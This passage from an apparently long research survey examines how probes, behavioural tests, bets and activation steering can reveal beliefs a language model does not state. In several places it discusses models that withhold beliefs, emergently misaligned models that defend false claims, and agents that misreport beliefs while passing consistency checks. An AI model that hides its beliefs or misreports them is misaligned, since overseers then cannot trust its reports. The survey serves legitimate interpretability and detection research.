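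This suggests that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but leaves its beliefs mostly alone. Challenging the models partly supports this. The model trained on answers in character stood by the character's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time. But the model given more thorough character training did so 62 per cent of the time, and the misaligned model stood by its own false claims 56 per cent of the time. Of these two, the model whose probe scores changed more defended its claims less often.

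Sturgeon and colleagues admit that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Their figures give this some support. Training raised the scores of Darwin's mistakes by 0.05, to 0.43, so the scores were about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average for false statements. These mistakes may score higher than ordinary falsehoods because they are more plausible, or because their style differs from that of the statements used to train the probe. However, the researchers also trained a second probe to tell claims a character would believe from claims the character would reject. Its direction had almost nothing in common with the truth probe's, so the truth probe was probably not just detecting what the character would say.

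Sturgeon and colleagues also had to decide whether to train a new probe for each altered model. This choice can greatly affect the results. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, 14 versions of the instructions to the same model gave AUCs between 0.08 and 1.00 when each version had its own probe, and between 0.875 and 1.00 when a single probe scored them all. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes, because changing a model's weights can change where it represents truth, but they also tried the original one. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gave changes at least as large as the new probes did. For the thorough character training, the original probe also scored the character's false beliefs higher, but it did not confirm that modern truths the character would have denied scored lower.

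A poor choice of layer could have made the study fail. The researchers trained their original probe on plain sentences and applied it to sentences in chat format. At layer 56 of the Llama model, the probe still distinguished true sentences from false ones with an AUC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance.

### Four standards

Since no single test can show that a probe measures belief, testers need several. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four. For a probe meant to score the office candidates, they could take the following form:

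- Accuracy: the probe should be right about settled facts that the model almost certainly knows. Score several hundred simple statements on subjects left out of the training, half of them false.
- Coherence: related statements should get related scores. Check that a statement and its negation add up to about 1, that paraphrases score alike, and that "A and B" never scores higher than A.
- Uniformity: one probe should work across subjects. Train it on cities and numbers, then test it, without changes, on who works for whom in an invented office.
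- Use: the model should rely on what the probe measures. Change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change as they would if its belief had changed.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and a probe can do well on one while failing another. Accuracy comes first because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the situation to learning an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, but found this much harder to test. Requiring accuracy is a problem when searching for hidden beliefs, because some of them may be false. A probe's accuracy on known facts can make it more credible,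 but whether a candidate is true doesn't show whether the probe has scored it correctly.

Coherence has the advantage that nobody needs to know the facts. Whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even is anyone's guess, but a model that gives high credence to both "even" and "odd" is incoherent. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, extend the idea from pairs to any set of claims. Scores are coherent if some assignment of probabilities to the possible situations would produce them. The incoherence of a set of scores q is its distance from the nearest coherent set p:

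incoherence(q) = minimum over coherent p of Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far apart two scores are, for example by their squared difference, (p − q)². The formula equals the consistency term of contrast-consistent search when ℓ is twice the squared difference and only a statement and its negation are compared.

Suppose that one person in the office leaked a document. A probe gives 0.5 to "Ahmed leaked it", 0.4 to "Ben leaked it" and 0.6 to "Ahmed or Ben leaked it". The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.9. The nearest coherent scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. Each differs from the original by 0.1, so the incoherence, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. If the penalty for each score is its squared distance from the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), the total penalty is 0.03 lower for the corrected scores than for the original ones,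 whether the culprit is Ahmed, Ben or somebody else. Hess and Levine cite a theorem that extends this to every penalty rule that rewards honest forecasts. Under any such rule, for every incoherent set of scores there is a coherent set with a lower penalty whatever the outcome.

A different ℓ, based on information theory, treats an inconsistency as more serious when the scores are close to 0 or 1:

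ℓ(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation add up to 0.1 more than 1, and so do scores of 0.9 and 0.2, but the second pair is about twice as incoherent on this measure.

Hess and Levine suggest training probes at several layers, on several wordings of many connected claims, to minimise their joint incoherence. If it stays high, either the model has no settled beliefs on the subject or the probes have failed to find them. Incoherence can be low even when the model is uncertain, since giving 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails is coherent. It can also be low for the reporter that imitates a consistent person, so the test can provide stronger evidence against a probe than for it.

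Uniformity is required partly for convenience. A model could represent truth one way for cities and another for people and still, in a sense, have beliefs. But a tester would then need labelled examples for each subject to find its direction, and these do not exist for the candidates that matter most. Herrmann and Levinstein allow the standard to change as methods improve. If researchers knew where a model represents each kind of claim, a method that used a different location for each kind would count as uniform, provided it worked across subjects.

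It is harder to test whether a model uses its representation of a belief than whether it uses one of grammar. If someone changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effects of changing a belief can't be predicted so simply, because they depend on the model's goal. True beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform the user or to deceive them, but it will say different things in each case. Experiments that alter activations, which a later section covers, have so far given mixed evidence that models use the directions probes find. Ying and colleagues found that adjusting activations along narrow truth directions made their model more confident in correct answers, while adjusting them along the direction common to all subjects made its performance slightly worse. The probe that works on the widest range of candidates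 may therefore not measure what the model relies on.

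## How far probe scores and spoken answers differ

A probe can help find an unexpressed belief only if its scores sometimes differ from what the model says. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found that their probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which means the two sometimes disagreed. But a withheld belief is only one possible cause of such a disagreement.

### Kinds of disagreement

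Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted the disagreements between linear probes and spoken answers in two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They asked questions with two possible answers and compared the probabilities that the model and the probe assigned to the right one. When the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure, they called it confabulation. When both were confident and only the probe was right, they called it "deception", a word they took from earlier work. They point out that a model that believes one thing and says another would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone does not show that a model is doing this. They also looked for heterogeneity, where the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

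Most of the disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common on only one of the three question sets, CREAK, a collection of true and false statements. GPT-J's answers to it were right 50.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while the probe was right 71.0 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each set and suspect that a better prompt would have changed the pattern, especially on CREAK.

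Much of the probes' lead came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95 per cent and the probe gives it 45 per cent. The probe counts as right, but it has detected only some reason for doubt, which doesn't show that the model has a hidden belief in the right answer. On a set of science questions, a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities was right more often than the probe alone (90.5 per cent against 88.6 for GPT-J), so the model's answers contained information that the probe had missed.

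### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that applies equally to probe scores and to answers. They take a question, collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, and pair each right answer with each wrong one. A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to S is the share of pairs that S ranks correctly:

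K(S) = (number of pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (number of pairs)

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and the wrong ones 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01. The first right answer is more probable than two of the wrong ones and the second is more probable than one, so K is 3/6, or 0.5. If a probe scores the right answers 0.9 and 0.7, and the wrong ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, it ranks all six pairs correctly and K is 1.

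An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's output, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score beats every external one by a margin:

average K(internal) > highest average K(external) + Δ

The margin Δ excludes differences that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions from a public database. The questions were about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. These questions normally have one right answer, which is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer, which it builds by choosing the most likely token at each step, and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. For 64 per cent of questions, the model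 did not produce the database's answer, so the researchers added it. Another model then judged which answers were right.

There were three external scores: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it, known as P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe. The probe had a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent overall, 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

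In 56 per cent of the questions, every answer the model generated was wrong. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never generated it. The figure is 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where no other wording of the right answer appeared and the model gave the database's answer a probability below 1 per cent.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six answers were:

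| Answer | Right? | Probability of answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The answer probabilities rank three of the eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

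The probe is of limited use for getting such answers out of a model. Greedy answers had an average accuracy of 21.2 per cent, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the samples had always included the right answer.

### Could the probe supply the knowledge itself?

A probe's scores might reflect facts it learned in training rather than facts stored in the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the simplest form of this problem by training the probe on 2,000 other questions and removing any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one asked about in one set was an answer in the other. The probe therefore could not have learned who makes the B58 from its training questions. Halving the training set made little difference, which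 is more consistent with the probe learning a general pattern than with it memorizing facts.

They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. Each training pair combined the model's greedy answer, which was right, with a wrong answer that the model gave at a temperature of 2. If they had used whatever answers the model gave, the right ones would have come mainly from questions it could answer and the wrong ones from questions it could not. The probe could then have learned to detect whether the model can answer a question, which does not help in choosing between answers to the same question.

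With this training, a probe could still learn to favour tidy, conventional names. The right answers in training matched the database's wording exactly, while sampling at a high temperature tends to produce odd strings. The right answers that the researchers added to the test also had the database's wording, so the same shortcut could have helped the probe there. The experiment did not compare the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone, which would have shown how much this matters.

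Other work suggests that the form of an answer can help a good deal in predicting whether it is correct. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write conclusions to logical arguments and then predicted which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, gave an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The answers in the hidden-knowledge experiment are short names, so their form is probably less useful for predicting whether they are correct.

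Evidence is mixed on whether activations predict correctness better than text does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved on features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points. According to *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), activations do better than asking a model to judge the answer, but classifiers that read only the text recover about half of that advantage. On trivia questions, though, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that simple features of the wording were weak predictors of whether a model's second answer would be right (AUC 0.585).

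A probe may also detect how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's activations predict whether it will answer a question correctly, compared with the activations of a different model reading the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well. Models tend to fail on the same questions. On only the factual questions where two models differed, a model's own activations had a small advantage, closing about 5 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score. They had no advantage in mathematics.

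The hidden-knowledge experiment's definition avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question, which is equally hard whichever answer one considers. A probe that separates true from false statements across many subjects may be detecting the model's uncertainty, but uncertainty about the B58 does not by itself favour Volvo over BMW.

The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the external scores came from the model without further training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than a probe on the original model for two of the three question sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 per cent. This training changes the model, so the result does not show what the original would have said, but it suggests that part of a probe's lead can come from training on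 the task. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) also reports that probes extracted the right outputs from small networks before the networks could produce them. What the probes themselves had learned may partly explain this result.

### Ranking an answer first and believing it

Even if the probe adds nothing of its own, a right answer that it ranks first may not be a belief. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" the highest score, 0.465, and "Volvo" the second highest, 0.080. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would mark none of the six answers as believed. K is still a perfect 1 because it depends only on the order. Under Fierro and colleagues' weaker definition of belief, ranking first meets the requirement for comparison with the alternatives but not the requirement for high confidence.

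The length of the list also matters, because a random ranking puts a single right answer first one time in six when there are six answers, and one time in 200 when there are 200. For the questions about marriages, the figures that Gekhman and colleagues give for checking their judge imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question, so luck cannot explain many first places there. Mistakes by the judge are a bigger worry, because one wrong label can make a perfect ranking imperfect or the reverse. For questions about manufacturers, about 9 per cent of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong.

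Gekhman and colleagues also did not test related facts, and they used only one wording of each question, although their definition averages over paraphrases. A high K is therefore evidence that the model associates a question with an answer, but it is not enough to show that the model believes the answer.

Activations can also contain more than one answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes trained on the same model, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90 per cent accurate, and the probe for the right option was right more often than the model was, so the two probes often predicted different options. A high probe score for the right option therefore does not establish which option the model treats as true.

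The Volvo example also gives reason to doubt that such knowledge is unexpressed. P(True) for "Volvo Buses" is 0.980, so Gemma would almost certainly accept the answer if asked whether it is correct. If the set of prompts C includes that question, the model would assert the proposition. A tester would learn very little from its assent, because it would accept "BMW Group" just as readily, but the model would still have expressed the proposition.

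### Whether a better question would close the gap

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and the experiment tested three. P(True), which asks the model to check an answer, was the best of the three throughout. The gap on Llama is small because of P(True), as the other two scores did much worse there. An untested external score might do better still, such as one that lets the model reason before checking, shows it examples or combines the three scores. The result therefore shows a gap between this probe and these three scores, and the gap that the definition describes may be smaller.

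Villuri and colleagues found a case where most of a gap disappeared. They gave models 1,200 arguments, half with a valid conclusion and half with a conclusion altered to make it invalid, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, while a probe told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.964. This looks like knowledge that the model never expresses. But the researchers also calculated

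margin = (raw score of "YES") − (raw score of "NO")

and this number, which needs no probe, reached an AUC of 0.887. The margin was higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all of them, valid or not, so the model always chose "yes". Moving the cut-off to a value chosen on other arguments raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the margin had shrunk to 0.008.

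They propose using the two measurements to find out why a model's answers contain no information. If the margin separates true from false, the model's cut-off is badly placed. If only the probe does, the model has computed something that its output fails to reflect. If neither does, there may be nothing to find. To test the last case, they asked the smallest model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the margin and the probe were both close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.58. For two or three moves they scored 0.59 and 0.70, so the probe detected information that the output mostly lacked.

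Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They make a good case for yes-or-no verdicts by small models, but it does not carry over to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K measures only the order of the answers and moving a cut-off does not change that order. The probe also beat P(True), which is a score of the kind that Villuri and colleagues recommend.

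All three models in the hidden-knowledge experiment have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied newer and much larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The developers do not release these models' weights, so the researchers could not use a probe and tested behaviour instead. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model answered four questions about it correctly more often than not. Two of the four reversed the usual question, for example "Which band first played at this club?" instead of "Where did this band first play?"

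The best models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer at once. Letting reasoning models think first recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall at once. Reverse questions were harder to answer than direct ones, but most models did no worse on them when they could choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's activations.

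This does not replicate the probe experiment, and the leading passage may help a model to guess. But it makes 1,000 failed attempts with the same prompt less significant. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning produces correct answers that are otherwise "effectively unreachable", even for simple factual questions. Reasoning may even make such answers common.

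### Answers that the model has not given yet

A probe score and a model's words can also differ because the model has not finished its reply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how early a preference for an answer becomes stable. In their basic task, Qwen3-4B had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even, writing five lines with the verdict on the last. Stopping the model halfway and letting it finish would have shown nothing, because it always chose the likeliest token and so would have repeated the same ending. Instead, at each token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with each answer at that point:

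δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Each probability is the sum of the probabilities of several wordings of the answer. A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 per cent of the two answers' combined probability, and a δ of −2 means the same for "no". Zhang and colleagues defined the moment of commitment as the first token at which δ is at least 2 in the direction of the eventual answer and after which its sign doesn't change before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from that point until the answer can be read in the text.

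In the basic task, the answer became readable after 43 tokens on average, and the model had committed to it 17 tokens earlier. Across four versions of the task, the average lead ranged from 17 to 31 tokens. The lead was shorter but still positive in a repeat with stricter formatting. The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is true. When comparing two sums, the model was right only 84 per cent of the time, and in eight of the wrong replies it had committed to its mistake about 19 tokens before the answer became readable.

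Zhang and colleagues do not claim to measure belief in general. Their δ depends on the wordings they chose, and they can identify the moment of commitment only after seeing that the preference did not switch. Altering activations to push δ in either direction moved it slightly but did not reliably change the final answer. The model also goes on to state the answer, so this kind of preference is not an unexpressed belief in the sense used here.

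*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a probe can predict whether an answer will be right before the model gives it. Among replies that had given no answer after 48 tokens, the probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens. In comparisons between different questions, however, the probe did not beat every method that used only visible text.

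These results suggest that it is fairer to compare a probe's score with the model's finished reply, and preferably with many replies, than with a partial one. A probe may give a high score to "The sum is even" while the text still contains no verdict, and the difference between the score and the text may disappear 20 tokens later.

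## Testing whether the model acts on the proposition

A probe can give a proposition a high score even if the proposition doesn't affect what the model does. But if a model believes p, that belief should affect its choices and inferences, including ones that never mention p. Behaviour can therefore reveal beliefs that a model denies, as the gender model's health advice does.

### Designing a test

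The tester needs a task that does not mention p but whose best answer depends on whether p is true. For the gender model, the tester could give a user's age, height and weight and ask how much energy the user's body needs at rest. A common formula gives a figure 166 kilocalories a day lower for a woman than for a man with the same measurements, so a single estimate would show which gender the model had assumed.

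A task also needs a matched control. Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example has read emails containing clues that Ben leaked a document, though no email states that he did. The tester asks the assistant to choose Ben or Carla to review a confidential draft. If the assistant believes Ben leaked the document, it has a reason to choose Carla. But it might choose her only because it favours her name or the second option on a list, so the tester repeats the task with the two names swapped throughout the emails. If the assistant chooses Carla in 90 of 100 runs with the original emails and in 15 of 100 after the swap, something in the emails must explain the difference.

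Something in the emails other than the leak might explain the model's behaviour, such as a complaint that Ben reads drafts carelessly. A closer control removes the clues to the leak but keeps the complaint. The tester can also check for a general dislike of Ben by asking who should organise the summer party, where the leak hardly matters. When a belief comes from training, there are no emails to edit, so the natural control is the same model before that training. Cywiński and colleagues used the original Gemma in this way.

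Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend "severe" tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a model would almost certainly fail it if the hypothesis were false. Adding more tasks doesn't always make a test more severe. A model that chose at random would avoid Ben in all ten tasks only once in 1,024 attempts, but a model that disliked Ben for some other reason would do it every time. It is better to use tasks where the other possible explanations for the choice differ.

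The time between the question and the task also matters. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated such questions or read about them, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. A tester who asks the question early in a conversation and sets the task much later may therefore mistake a change of belief for a gap between words and actions.

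### Bets and credences

The choice between Ben and Carla shows at most which way the model leans. Bets can put limits on its credence. If a bet gains W when p is true and loses L when p is false, an agent with credence c expects to gain cW − (1 − c)L. It should accept when this is above zero, which is the same as

c > L / (W + L)

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) uses a bet that gains 4 euros or loses 6. The threshold is a credence of 0.6, at which the bettor would expect to break even.

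A series of bets with different thresholds can bracket a credence. Suppose a model responds to five bets on p as follows:

| Gain if p is true | Loss if p is false | Accept if credence is above | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20% | accepts |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | accepts |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | accepts |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | refuses |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | refuses |

These choices put the credence between 67 and 80 per cent. The tester can narrow this range by offering a bet that gains 1 or loses 3, which has a threshold of 75 per cent. If the model accepts about half the time over many runs, 75 per cent is a good estimate. If it had refused the second bet and accepted the fourth, no single credence would explain its choices. The tester should also offer bets on the negation of p, because a model that refuses bets on both sides at every price may just be avoiding bets.

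Bets have a weakness as a test for withheld beliefs because an ordinary bet names the proposition, and a model that denies p can just as easily refuse the bet. The tester can disguise the bet as a practical decision, such as whether to spend an hour checking Ben's copy of a draft when a leak would create ten hours of work. If the check would reliably prevent a leak, it is worth making when the model's credence that Ben will leak the draft is above 10 per cent. But this tests what the model believes Ben will do, and the tester wanted to know what it believes he has already done.

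Bets on several related propositions can show that an agent's credences are inconsistent. In an earlier example, the scores were 0.5 for "Ahmed leaked it", 0.4 for "Ben leaked it" and 0.6 for "Ahmed or Ben leaked it", where only one person was responsible. An agent with these credences would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth 1 euro if Ahmed leaked the document, and 40 cents for a similar ticket on Ben. It would also sell, for 60 cents, a ticket worth 1 euro if either of them did. It would then lose 30 cents whoever leaked the document, because its winnings on the two tickets it bought would equal what it owed on the one it sold. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

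Andrews and Sarkar (*Dutch Books for Language Models*, 2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold. So a model that gives one proposition a probability of 75 per cent may give a different probability to a logically equivalent one, or even to the same one in a longer prompt.

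### The same choice from different goals

The betting rule assumes that the tester knows what the model wants. Suppose that a loss matters λ times as much to the model as a gain of the same size. It should then accept when

c / (1 − c) > λL / W

Suppose a model switches between accepting and refusing a bet on p when it stands to gain 1 if p is true and lose 3 if p is false. If it weighs losses and gains equally (λ = 1), its credence in p is 0.75. If losses matter twice as much to it as gains, the same choices imply a credence of 0.86. If they matter only a third as much, its credence is 0.5, so it leans neither way on p.

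Larger differences in goals can reverse the conclusion. An assistant that believes Ben leaked the document and wants to protect the draft will choose Carla. So will an assistant that believes Carla leaked it and wants the draft to leak. According to a principle that Chalmers discusses, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. The principle connects belief, desire and action, but a tester who observes only the action can't work out the belief or the desire.

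One remedy is to compare p with a known chance. The tester asks the model to choose between 10 points if p is true and 10 points if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red, and varies the number of red balls. Both options offer the same prize and neither involves a loss, so λ doesn't matter. If the model chooses p when 70 balls are red and the draw when 80 are, its credence in p is between 70 and 80 per cent, provided that it wants the points and has no other reason to care whether p is true.

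The points may not affect the model's choices. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) reports a small experiment in which models bet an invented currency called LLMCoin. The researchers concede they did very little to convince the models that the currency mattered, and in a few runs the models spent more than they had.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Researchers can test a model's stated probabilities against its decisions without assuming that it has any particular goal. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the models the same evidence and asked for a diagnosis. They propose two conditions that the probabilities must meet to explain the decisions.

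One condition is that the model's decisions provide no information about the disease beyond its stated probability. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of having the disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 18 have it, and not in the other 60, of whom 12 have it. The stated probability is right on average, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But 45 per cent of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, so the model used information in its decisions that its stated probability did not reflect.

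The other condition is that decisions move with the stated probability. If the model can only diagnose the disease or rule it out, it must not diagnose less often as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues also let models decline to decide, so they needed a more general rule. Let q_a(c) be the share of cases with stated probability c in which the model takes action a, and let d_a be how much more useful that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The sum

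m(c) = Σ_a q_a(c) · d_a

must not fall as c rises. The tester doesn't have to know the values d_a. A model passes if any set of them works, as long as they are not all equal.

Yamin and colleagues prove that data meet both conditions exactly when they could have come from a roughly rational agent that held the probabilities it stated. The agent can have almost any goals, as long as they depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that limit, one could explain any pattern of decisions by supposing the agent liked making exactly those decisions for those patients.

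The experiment covered heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases of each. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information about the disease that the stated probability lacked, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15.2 per cent for Llama and by 5 to 6 per cent for the others, and for two of those three the margin of error included zero. Stated probability and decisions clearly rose together in nine combinations. Six more were consistent with the weaker requirement that decisions never move in the opposite direction to the stated probability, and Llama failed it on fever.

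The extra information in the decisions looks like something the models know and do not state, but it could also come from noise. When asked again about the same patient, the models gave probabilities that varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a decision made in a separate conversation could add information just because a single report is imprecise. The test also requires knowing the truth, and while a tester can look up whether a patient was ill, they usually can't do the same for the office leak. Passing the test would not rule out deception either, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still meet both conditions, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge.

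Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, build the noise into their method. They treat a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that each answer reflects imperfectly, and they test whether a z inferred from some answers predicts the others. The chance of a positive decision depends on z as follows:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

Here β is positive, so a higher z always makes a positive decision more likely. The cases concerned screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case involved 16 prompts, of which three asked for some kind of probability and 13 asked for a decision. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Using two numbers for each belief instead of one did not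 improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions from one stated probability were over 90 per cent as good as predictions from all the other answers together.

Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, told that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained 4 points if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. The probability at which a model acts should be the same in all three versions, and it nearly was for GPT-5.6 Terra. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet, as they would if they gave more weight to losses than to gains.

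Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models on a betting market, even accurate and well-calibrated ones, often bet against their own beliefs. Newer models may be more consistent, but the studies' methods differ too much to be sure.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. A tester should therefore take the stated probability and the decision from copies of the model that have the same reasoning, or the two may reflect different beliefs.

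All 16 prompts were openly about the event, and nobody had given the models a reason to hide anything. A model that denied p and avoided every decision that would reveal that it believed p would appear to have a low z. Agreement between a model's numbers and its decisions is good evidence that the model is consistent, but it is evidence of honesty only if some of the decisions are ones the model would not connect with p.

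### Changing the internal state

Behavioural tests can show that a model acts as if p were true, and a probe can show that some internal state correlates with p. To connect the two, researchers change the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Chalmers distinguishes the information a state carries about the world from how the system uses it. Probes measure information, and he argues that an intervention provides stronger evidence because it tests use.

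If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation, the reading is u · h. A tester who wants the reading to be t can replace h with

h′ = h + (t − u · h)u

This changes the reading but leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. For the office assistant, the tester would change the reading for "Ben leaked it" from high to low and give it the reviewing task again. If the assistant now chooses Ben about as often as it chooses Carla, the state that the probe reads probably influences the choice.

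The most convincing result is one where altering a model's representation changes its output by exactly the predicted amount. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes transformers that learn to predict sequences involving several interacting agents and come to represent each agent's beliefs separately. The researchers replaced one of these representations with its value from a different sequence. Because the setting was artificial, they could calculate what the next-token probabilities should be after the change and compare them with the model's. As controls, they used a change that should have no effect and values from an unrelated sequence. They could change the beliefs one at a time. They also mixed old and new values in varying proportions, and concluded that the model had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than memorising particular cases. Nobody can calculate how often an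 office assistant should choose Ben, so a tester can predict only the direction of the change in that case.

The best direction for reading a belief may not be the best for changing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that altered activations to make models more truthful. In both, the mass-mean probe's direction worked better than those of the logistic and contrast-consistent probes. A logistic probe may rely partly on features that the model does not use. If changing the activations along one probe's direction has no effect, the tester should try other probes' directions before concluding that the model does not use the belief. The model might also store the same information somewhere the change did not reach.

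An effect can also be misleading, because a large change to the activations in any direction may damage the model's reasoning and so change its answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) measured this by pushing activations along a direction that predicts a model's eventual yes-or-no answer, and separately along a direction at right angles to it. The second push reversed a non-negligible share of the answers, but the first reversed more, and the difference was especially clear in the larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Both pushes had little effect in a model trained to reason at length. The evidence is the difference between the two effects, so a tester who tried only the first push would overstate it.

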